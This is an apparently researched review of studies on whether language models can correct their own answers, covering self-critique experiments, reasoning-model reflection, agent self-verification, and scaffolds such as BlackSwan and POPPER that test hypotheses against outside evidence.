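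Random guessing can raise scores considerably under that arrangement. CommonSenseQA, one of the test sets, has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% correctly on its first try. Up to two more tries, picking at random from the remaining options whenever it was wrong, would have raised that to about 88%. Self-correction with the same stopping rule raised it to 89.7%.

Huang and colleagues then removed the correct answers. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using its review, for up to two rounds. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining several facts, and the models had to answer these from memory.

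| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when right | Two rounds, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain became a loss. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA. But GPT-3.5's loss on CommonSenseQA is large. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look relevant, which make it easy for a model reconsidering its first choice to switch to another.

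Self-Refine included a task in which the model had to work a list of given concepts into a text, and the prompt for the criticism explained the requirements more fully than the prompt for the first draft. The criticism helped mainly by giving the model this fuller explanation. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, compared with 53.0 under the original prompt, and several rounds of self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

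Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers to four kinds of puzzle that a simple program can mark. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it had rejected it, up to 15 times. For comparison, a program that is always right judged the attempts instead, and told GPT-4 only whether each one was correct.

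| Puzzle | Wrong answers GPT-4 rejects | Right answers GPT-4 rejects | Discrimination | Score, one try | Score, GPT-4 judges | Score, program judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 89.6% | 20.7% | 4.3 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 93.5% | 95.8% | 0.98 | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 81.4% | 15.5% | 5.3 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% | 97.1% | 1.02 | 4% | 0% | 10% |

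In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, and its verdicts were worth nothing. Its accuracy as a judge hides this. It judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, but most of them were wrong, and a critic that rejected every one would have scored 76.4%. In Blocksworld, where discrimination was highest, self-criticism did help. (The paper's overall accuracy for Blocksworld, 71.8%, does not agree with its error rates, which imply 82.4%, so the 5.3 is less certain than the other ratios.)

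Judging answers fairly well may not be enough when most of them are wrong. GPT-4 solved only 5% of Game of 24 puzzles at the first try, so if it judged at the rates in the table, only about 29% of the answers it approved would be right. Its comments could also mislead the next attempt. In a few cases it worked out that an expression came to 24 but still marked it wrong, and in graph colouring it objected to links that did not exist.

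Stechly and colleagues also dropped the criticism, asked GPT-4 the same question 15 times, and let the program pick any correct answer. The scores of 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% were close to those in the last column. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because the score rose to 87% when the program pointed out the first mistake in each plan.

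*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, a 2024 reply, reports that models can correct themselves if the prompt does not hint that the answer is wrong and the temperature, a setting for randomness, is zero. It covers four models and six datasets and gives no error bars. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 under both conditions, telling them to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and both models still lost accuracy. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues later reviewed the dispute and, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), concluded that nobody had shown that prompted models could correct themselves from their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

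### Testing whether shared errors are to blame

These experiments show that self-criticism often failed, but not that it failed because critic and author make the same errors. Some researchers assume this explanation. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) takes it as a premise that the bias is "structurally inevitable" when agents run on one base model. That premise would also count against putting copies of a model in opposing roles.

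Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of questions. The models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Lu and colleagues measured each judge by its "verifier gain", the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier example, where 70% of answers are right, the first critic has a gain of 12 percentage points and the second 24.

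Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging those of models from other families. The gain shrank as the judge's answers became more similar to those of the model it judged. More accurate models were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Errors shared by the judge and the model it judged would produce all of these results.

Lu and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the newer models' low gain from self-judging. A reasoning model may already have checked its work before it answers, which leaves few errors for a second check to find. The researchers searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the low gain is not evidence that the newer models check badly.

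*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates what a model knows from whether it uses that knowledge. Tsui presented each problem with a mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it, and had the model continue from there. In the simplest example, the mistake is that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected this claim when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own reply.

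Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as the proportion by which accuracy drops when the mistake is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of mistakes in the user's message and 20% in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning, tested on three datasets with about 2,000 problems in total. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

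The models knew enough to correct these mistakes, but most of the mistakes were not their own, so the result is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it first appears. When Tsui took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, as one would expect from the shared-error argument, though Tsui points out that the test cannot establish this. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many everyday errors a model could fix by treating its own work as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* proposes a similar approach, in which the model reviews its work in a new session, but does not measure the blind spot directly.

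Tsui also found that adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking mode off, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 12% to 87%, slightly above the 84% it scored with thinking on. Since every problem in the benchmark contains a mistake, these scores measure how readily a model abandons a wrong answer, not how often "Wait" would make it abandon a right one.

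Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did slightly better on two of the three datasets when the mistake was in its own reply. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since the examples used to train reasoning models are full of words like "wait" and "hmm", which are rare in ordinary training examples.

### Second thoughts in reasoning models

A model that often writes "wait" may still rarely correct itself. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after reaching an answer. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics sets. Another model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of its marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues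 counted all the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where it might have done more good.

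A good critic should confirm a right first answer, and on the easiest of the five sets the best models get more than 95% right, so the 90% figure is less bad than it sounds. The share of wrong answers that the models repaired is more informative, and it can be estimated for Qwen3-8B. When Kang and colleagues cut off its reasoning at the first candidate answer, it scored 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it ran to the end. Reflection therefore repaired, on balance, about a fifth of the wrong first answers, a real benefit that required about 40% more text. Two less accurate models seem to have repaired less. After Kang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples, a right answer followed a wrong one only 4% to 6% of the time.

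Kang and colleagues did not count the checks that models make before they reach an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds 19.1 of these per solution, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a model corrected a step before reaching an answer, the new step was more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is compatible with this finding, although it seems to point the other way. It used GPT-5 to judge whether each recheck, including rechecks of intermediate results, had revealed a mistake, and found that 85% to 95% had not. If a model makes 19 checks per solution and 5% to 15% of them reveal a mistake, it corrects about one to three steps, and in a long calculation one wrong step is enough to make the result wrong.

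The claim that a model cannot correct itself without outside information is therefore false for reasoning models, which do so while they work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training can make small models better at it. The studies support the narrower claim that once a model has settled on an answer, more thought seldom changes it.

### When checking is easier than producing

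Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct an answer does not give the correct one in the first place. Defenders of self-criticism usually reply that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check them is quick. A model also writes its answer from left to right and tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so on rereading it may be able to recognise a bad start that it could not avoid.

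*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sets out the argument in terms of logical deduction. It treats statements as points in a network, with an arrow from one statement to another that follows from it. To prove a conclusion, a model has to find a route to it from the premises, and it may have to try a great many. Checking a proof only requires confirming that each arrow on the proposed route exists.

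Self-criticism works only if the model can tell valid steps from invalid ones. A model with the wrong leap-year rule will accept a wrong step when it reasons and again when it checks. Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, since the checker only has to look at each link in turn. GPT-4 could not check colourings reliably because it invented links. Stechly and colleagues doubt that a task's mathematical difficulty has much effect on how well a language model does it, because they think the model mostly retrieves patterns resembling its training data. That doubt is less persuasive than it was in 2024, because later reasoning models write out their checks step by step, but a model still has to be able to follow a short proof of correctness to benefit from it.

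The argument applies better to slips than to false beliefs. A model that drops a minus sign has learned the rule it broke and can find the error by rechecking its steps. Mathematics and logic involve many such steps, and Lu and colleagues found that judging answers helped most in those subjects, although models gained little on any task from judging their own.

Answering a factual question often involves no reasoning steps that a model could check. If it gives the wrong year for a battle, it has to check the answer against the same memory. But people can recognise a name they failed to recall, and a model might too. One group of researchers found no advantage for checking when Qwen-2 answered the questions in Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual queries. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes the inference that facts are an exception. It argues that the advantage exists but can disappear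 for facts that the training data covers well, presumably because the model can already produce those. If so, checking would help most with facts the model half remembers.

Programming has the advantage that a model can check its work by running it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They found the moment at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment, and ran the official marking program on it. They could then compare the agent's own verdict with the truth. (Three language models, one of them also among the ten agents, located these moments and classified the verdicts. On a sample that people had checked, they were right between 77% and 87% of the time.)

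The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases without being told to. On average they detected 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones, so their discrimination was at least 6. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions and Opus 4.8 detected 58%, both with a discrimination above 5. An objection from these agents is strong evidence that a solution is wrong. Only 13% of the solutions in which GPT-5.5 found a fault were correct. The agents also made good use of what they found. GPT-5.5 went from 49% of solutions correct at the first complete attempt to 79% at the end, and Opus 4.8 went from 49% to 78%.

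The agents' approval of their own solutions is much less informative. When GPT-5.5 found nothing wrong with its solution, the solution was correct 64% of the time, up from 49% before the check. The agents that solved the most tasks tended to detect a smaller share of their own errors than weaker agents did. Qwen3.5-9B, which made many more mistakes, detected 70% of them. Perhaps a strong agent's remaining mistakes are subtler.

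Luo and colleagues counted a check only if the agent obtained evidence from outside itself, such as a program's output, so none of this is intrinsic self-correction. In one case, the agent GLM-5.2 wrote a mathematical proof that looked complete, but the proof-checking program rejected it and identified the line with the error. GLM-5.2 rewrote that part, and the new version passed. The program's result did not depend on the model's mistaken idea of what followed from what. But the agent still chose what to run, and an agent that has misread the task can write a test that contains the same misreading.

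## The case for turning each objection into an outside test

People who take this view accept that a model seldom improves a settled answer by thinking about it again. They think an objection is worth only as much as the test it leads to, however persuasive it sounds. They say the model should write down what result would show that it is wrong, and then look for that result.

Before looking at the monthly counts, the model in the hospital example would write that if infections were already falling when the hand-washing policy began, the policy did not start the fall. The model could still explain away an early fall after seeing the counts, but the explanation would contradict what it had written, whereas a model that looked at the counts first would have no written condition to contradict.

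### An agent that tries to refute its next action

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents BlackSwan, a scaffold for agents that act on a user's accounts by writing short pieces of code. Code that only reads information runs at once. If the code would change something, such as by sending money or deleting a file, BlackSwan holds it back and takes the agent through three steps.

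In one example, a user has phone alarms for work meetings and asks the agent to disable the alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. The agent searches the mail for "cancel meeting", finds two messages, and proposes to disable two alarms.

1. *Expect.* The agent predicts what the action will achieve, which here is to disable the alarms for the two cancelled meetings. The prediction covers this action only, so that unfinished parts of the task do not count against it.
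2. *Suspect.* The agent lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong and ties each one to an element of the code or to the wording of the task. One suspicion was that somebody might have cancelled in different words.
3. *Test.* The agent looks for evidence on each suspicion, using only commands that change nothing. It then has to mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, the last being for those it cannot settle without acting. It searched for phrases such as "postpone" and "cannot make" and found a message with the subject "Skip this time?" from a third coworker.

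A single confirmed suspicion blocks the action. The agent then rewrites the action, and the new version goes through the same steps. In this case, the new version disabled all three alarms. After three rewrites, BlackSwan runs the latest version even if a suspicion remains.

Oh and colleagues gave the same task to ACCORD, a scaffold that looks for evidence that an action is right. ACCORD also checked for missed cancellations, but it searched for "cancel", found the same two meetings, and approved the action. Both searches would have missed anyone who cancelled without using that word. Wason's students made much the same mistake when they tested 8-10-12.

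The agent makes its prediction before it gathers new observations, so it cannot adjust the prediction to fit them. It also fixes its list of suspicions before it searches, because otherwise it could raise only the ones it expected to dismiss, or drop one that the evidence was starting to support. Scientists preregister studies for similar reasons, publishing their hypotheses before they collect data.

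### How much the order and the direction matter

The main test was AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications, with 168 normal tasks and 417 harder ones. An agent passes a task only if the accounts end up exactly as they should. The comparison was between ACCORD and two other scaffolds. ReAct runs every action immediately, and ACE gives the agent a guide to strategies and pitfalls drawn from training tasks. All three ran on Qwen3.5-27B and saw one worked example.

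| Scaffold | Normal, thinking on | Harder, thinking on | Normal, thinking off | Harder, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4% | 58.4% | 70.0% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 80.2% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD | 79.4% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.7% | 84.1% | 81.5% |

On the harder tasks with thinking on, BlackSwan scored 14.9 percentage points above the best competing figure, the 69.8% that ACCORD's developers reported. They had released no code, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its description. With thinking off, BlackSwan led by 25.2 points. But using only one worked example favored BlackSwan. With three, ACCORD scored 69.3% on the same tasks with thinking off, which cuts the lead to about 12 points.

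BlackSwan differs from ACCORD in more than the direction of its search. For example, it makes the agent match the task's wording to the available commands, and it allows many more look-ups. Oh and colleagues therefore ran four versions of their own system on the harder tasks with thinking off. They varied whether the agent asked how the action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right, and whether it listed what to check before looking or decided as it went.

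| | List fixed before looking | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for this to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong added 5.6 points when the agent fixed its list first, and almost nothing when it did not. This is the study's best evidence for stating refutation conditions in advance. It suggests that telling a model to look for disconfirming evidence may achieve little if the model can decide as it goes what counts. Oh and colleagues give no error bars for these four scores. Repeated runs of the full system varied by about three points, so the 5.6-point gain is probably real, but the 3.4-point gain from adding a fixed list to the confirming version is less certain.

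The two systems also assign the burden of proof differently. ACCORD approves an action unless it finds a violation, and it rejected 8.4% of the actions it checked. BlackSwan rejected 54.4%. Despite rejecting so many actions, BlackSwan objected mostly in the right cases at the last step, where the agent declares the task finished. It objected in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9% of those that ended in success, a ratio of about 7. ACCORD's ratio was 0.4, which means it objected more often in tasks that succeeded. These ratios are rough, because an objection can itself turn a failure into a success. In 53% of its failures, ACCORD never checked the application where the mistake was, compared with 11% for BlackSwan.

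BlackSwan also helped three other models on the harder tasks, in one run each. Qwen3-4B went from 12% with ReAct to 28% with BlackSwan, MiniMax M2.7 from 53% to 74%, and GLM-5.3-Flash from 78% to 84%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 38% to 51%. Some of that gain may have come from its checking prompts, which also included an explanation of how the shop works and the fact that every task was written for a product in the catalogue. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, ReAct already succeeded 98.8% of the time, and BlackSwan reached 99.5%.

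This checking is expensive. With thinking on, a harder AppWorld task cost about 45 cents with BlackSwan and 5 cents with ReAct. The extra cost may be worth it to avoid sending money to the wrong person, but few people would pay it for every routine request.

### Adding up evidence from several tests

In BlackSwan, one confirmed suspicion is enough to decide the question, because an email either exists or does not. Most scientific evidence is weaker, so a model that runs several experiments needs a way to combine their results. It also needs protection against false positives, which become more likely with each added experiment. If a researcher runs five independent experiments on an effect that does not exist, and accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in ten, the probability of at least one false discovery is 41%.

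Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, addressed this problem with a system called POPPER. (This is a different Huang from the one who disputed self-correction in 2023.) The hypothesis might be, for example, that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. One model designs an experiment on existing biological databases. It has access to the layout of the tables but not the data it is about to test, so it cannot choose an experiment for its favourable result. A model given another prompt scores the experiment's relevance to the hypothesis and discards weak proposals. A second agent then writes and runs the analysis.

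POPPER tries to reject the *null hypothesis*, in this case that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. If it succeeds, it declares the original hypothesis validated. This is ordinary significance testing and, despite the system's name, nearly the reverse of Karl Popper's advice to try to refute one's own hypothesis. If the evidence falls short, the model is instructed to report the original hypothesis as false, even if it would otherwise judge it true. But POPPER has then found only a lack of evidence for an effect, and has not shown that the gene has none.

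The procedure is strict because each experiment must look for an effect that is absent whenever the null hypothesis is true. A correlation that would appear whether or not ZAP70 regulated interleukin-2 would not qualify, because finding it would be no reason to reject the null.

Each experiment yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. The usual guarantee for p-values fails when earlier results influence which test comes next or when to stop, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains. POPPER therefore converts each p-value, p, into an e-value, e:

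e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

With κ = ½, which the paper's figures imply, the e-value is 1 ÷ (2√p). A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes an e-value of 0.5. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which counts slightly against rejecting the null.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. Imagine starting with one dollar and staking everything you have on each experiment. An e-value of 5 multiplies your money by five, and an e-value of 0.5 halves it. To find your total, you multiply the e-values together:

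E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

POPPER stops and rejects the null when E reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. If α is 0.1, the threshold is 10. If the null is true, the game is fair, so your average holding can't exceed the dollar you began with, whenever you choose to stop. If you had more than a 10% chance of stopping with ten dollars or more, that alone would make the average more than a dollar. So the chance of a false rejection is at most 10%, and in general at most α.

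The paper gives the p-values from one investigation of ZAP70, from which the e-values can be worked out:

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do inherited differences in ZAP70's activity go with differences in the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
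| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The third experiment produced no p-value, and the published total implies that it counted as 0.5, which is a cautious choice. The fourth took the total past 10, so POPPER rejected the null and validated the hypothesis. A single experiment would have needed a p-value of 0.0025 or less to do that. Three experiments with p-values of 0.05 would also have been enough, since each has an e-value of about 2.24.

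### When the guarantee fails

To measure false positives, Huang, Jin and colleagues shuffled the columns of their data so that no real relationship could remain. With α set at 0.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, POPPER wrongly validated 8.2% of hypotheses about interleukin-2, 8.5% of those about another immune signal, and 10.3% of those in DiscoveryBench, a collection drawn from six fields. On the original data, it validated 58%, 59% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Another version ran the same kind of experiments but combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which is not designed for tests chosen one after another. Its false-positive rates were 26%, 17% and 31%.

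The mathematics limits wrong validations only if the model designs sound tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER wrongly validated 78% of the interleukin-2 hypotheses, although the formula and threshold were the same. Keeping Sonnet but removing the relevance check raised the rate of wrong validations from 8.2% to 34%. An irrelevant test can give a tiny p-value, which the formula then converts into strong evidence for the wrong claim.

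One false positive shows how this happens. The model proposed to test whether genetic variants near a gene called RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The agent that ran the analysis instead tested whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself, in a type of white blood cell that may not even produce interleukin-2. The result was highly significant but had no bearing on the hypothesis. The plan was sound and the agent obtained real external data, but it misread what they measured.

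Huang, Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to classify 128 failures. People checked 30 of its labels and agreed with 93% of them. The agent had misinterpreted a p-value in 36% of the failures, chosen tests too weak to settle anything in 28%, and tested something that did not follow from the hypothesis in 17%. Only one failure involved invented data. An outside test largely keeps the agent from making up evidence, but the agent still has to choose evidence and interpret it correctly.

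In POPPER, weak tests tend to shrink the running total, so they lead the system to miss true hypotheses more often than to accept false ones. It misses about four in ten true hypotheses, partly because it has only three to five experiments in which to reach the threshold. A model with an ordinary scaffold that keeps no such total has no comparable protection against accepting false hypotheses. It can run a weak test, get the expected result, and become more confident.

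Even when the false-positive rate is low, most validated hypotheses can be false. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses about genes and 50 are right. At a power of 58%, POPPER would validate 29 of the 50. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it would also validate 95 of the other 950, so about three-quarters of its discoveries would be wrong. Huang, Jin and colleagues note this limitation and suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* controls this rate when testing many hypotheses about how a model behaves. The problem matters most for language models because they can produce hypotheses far faster than anyone can check whether they are plausible.

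### Recording why a belief changed

POPPER uses a formula to determine how much each result counts. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, leave that judgement to the model but require it to keep a record. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives an agent a registry where it records each hypothesis, an observation the hypothesis predicts, and the probability that the hypothesis is true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving its reasons. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If it cannot test a hypothesis further, it can shelve it as dormant. The software never deletes an entry, so a person can later trace every change.

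The aim is partly to stop agents from ignoring evidence they have already found. In one run, the agent gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, attached evidence, lowered the probability to 0.16 and marked the hypothesis as refuted. By Bayes' rule, that change is justified if the evidence was nearly three times as likely to appear if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The agent did not calculate this ratio, but a reader of the registry can work it out and judge whether the evidence was that strong.

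Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three materials science questions about which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours for a family of compounds, and why. For one question, they ran the experiment three times with each of three models. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them. GPT-5.4-mini proposed an average of 6.7 and left 36% unresolved. GPT-4.1 resolved all its hypotheses in two runs, but in the third it proposed three hypotheses, ran calculations, and never attached the results to any of them.

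These figures show that a more capable model keeps better records, but they are far from showing that it reaches better conclusions. "Resolved" includes dormant hypotheses, and nobody scored the verdicts against known answers. The researchers report that the final rule in each run correctly predicted structures for compounds the agent had not examined when it formed the rule. This is the kind of advance prediction this view requires, but they don't say how many predictions the agent made or how many failed.

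They also compared the protocol with an agent that planned its work but had no registry. That agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, whereas agents with the registry updated their beliefs regularly. This difference is less impressive because only the agents with the registry had a tool for stating and changing beliefs. An agent without it might change its mind and leave no trace.

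More worryingly, every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent's confidence may have been justified, since many of these hypotheses combined earlier ones that had already passed tests. Or, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. The registry doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agent chooses the tests, certifies that each result is trustworthy, and decides how far to move the probability, so a biased agent could still fill in every field correctly. The researchers suggest automatic checks where possible, or a separate agent to review the evidence.

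### Where tests are cheap and decisive

When a model can easily run many tests and the results are clear, it matters less how well it chooses and interprets them. Personal-assistant tasks like those in AppWorld meet both conditions, because looking up a message takes a moment, changes nothing, and usually settles the question. Programming is nearly as good, since a program's output is either right or wrong, although someone has to know what the right output is. In formal mathematics, software can check every step of a proof, and the main remaining risk is that the model has translated the question into the wrong formal statement.

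A simulation gives quick, clear answers, but only about the simulation. Takahara and Mizoguchi caution that the rules their agent discovered describe one simulation method and may not hold for real materials. In genetics, database searches are easy to run but seldom decisive. POPPER had to infer what a gene does mostly from correlations, but its developers scored it against results from laboratory experiments that turned genes up or down in human immune cells. No agent could have repeated those experiments by writing code.

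The approach helps least when no test is available before the answer is due. A forecast about next year's election cannot be checked this year, and historians cannot rerun a war to see what caused it. A model can still look for documents that would count against its explanation, but it has to weigh them itself and can explain them away. Some objections concern what the user meant, and no look-up can resolve those. Oh and colleagues found that BlackSwan may repeatedly raise the same doubt about an ambiguous instruction, using more resources as it does so. They suggest that the agent should then ask the user.

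## The case for training the habit instead of prompting it

An outside test helps only if the model revises its hypothesis when the result contradicts it. Some researchers think this depends mostly on the model and barely on prompts or scaffolds. They argue that a scaffold can make an agent run a test, but training determines how the agent weighs the result. If they are right, developers who want an agent to weigh evidence better would have to train it to do so.

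### Scientific agents in eight domains

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs on scientific problems in eight domains. In four domains, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it has to discover something hidden. It might identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infer the layout of a resistor network from measurements. The eighth domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

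The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool requests as one stream of text. In structured tool calling, it makes the requests in a fixed format. The rest of the loop is the same.

To find out what determined success, Ríos-García and colleagues also gave each model separate questions about every domain and used the answers to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in task success that their statistical model could explain, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

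These percentages measure task success, not how the agents treated evidence, and they depend on which models and scaffolds were compared. If the models differ greatly and the scaffolds are nearly identical, the choice of model will explain most of the difference in success, but the comparison will show little about how much scaffold design can matter. Neither scaffold required the agent to look for counter-evidence or to state in advance what would prove it wrong. BlackSwan, which requires both, did far better than ReAct on the harder AppWorld tasks with the same model.

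Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning. This goes further than their account of the study's limits, which describes the scores as showing what minimal scaffolds achieve. However, BlackSwan's success on AppWorld does not show that a scaffold could fix scientific reasoning, because AppWorld tasks involve looking things up in someone's accounts.

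### How the agents treated evidence

The findings about evidence come from a second analysis, which covered only ReAct runs because those include written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the record of each run and labelled its steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the steps, for instance from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. Ríos-García and colleagues then searched these diagrams for patterns.

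In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence that it never used. In 71%, it never revised a hypothesis, and in only 26% did counter-evidence lead to a revision. The models differed considerably:

| Share of traces with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No revised hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A revision after counter-evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
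| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

(The text that introduces these figures in the paper's appendix puts revision after counter-evidence at only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. The overall 26% agrees with the table.)

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence ignored. The labelling rules treat everything a tool returns as evidence, so a long trace can easily contain an unused result. Claude performed best on the tasks and made the most tool calls, yet it appears to ignore evidence more often than GPT-OSS-120B. The rate was also highest, at 82%, in the domains where agents follow a known procedure and many results need no response. The other two headline figures have a similar weakness, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing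 to revise, and Ríos-García and colleagues do not report how often agents revised a hypothesis when the evidence called for it.

Three experts reviewed 25 traces to validate the labels. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with Claude on 95.7%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.067 between the experts, because they marked nearly everything as correct and so would have agreed most of the time by chance. An adjusted version designed for such lopsided data gave 0.853.

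So the labels Claude supplied were probably mostly right. It is less clear how many arrows it left out, and evidence counts as unused when its arrow is missing. Claude's instructions were to omit an arrow when in doubt. In the paper's example of unused evidence, an agent obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right answer. It wrote that it would focus on the methyl esters in the list, but then tested one that could not have been on the list because its formula was different. The agent used the list badly but did not quite ignore it. Claude also labelled some of its own traces, and those had the highest rate of revision.

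The differences between models still favour training the habit over prompting it. All three models worked in the same scaffold, but Claude revised a hypothesis after counter-evidence about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap may reflect formatting errors, since GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed responses in 41% of its traces.

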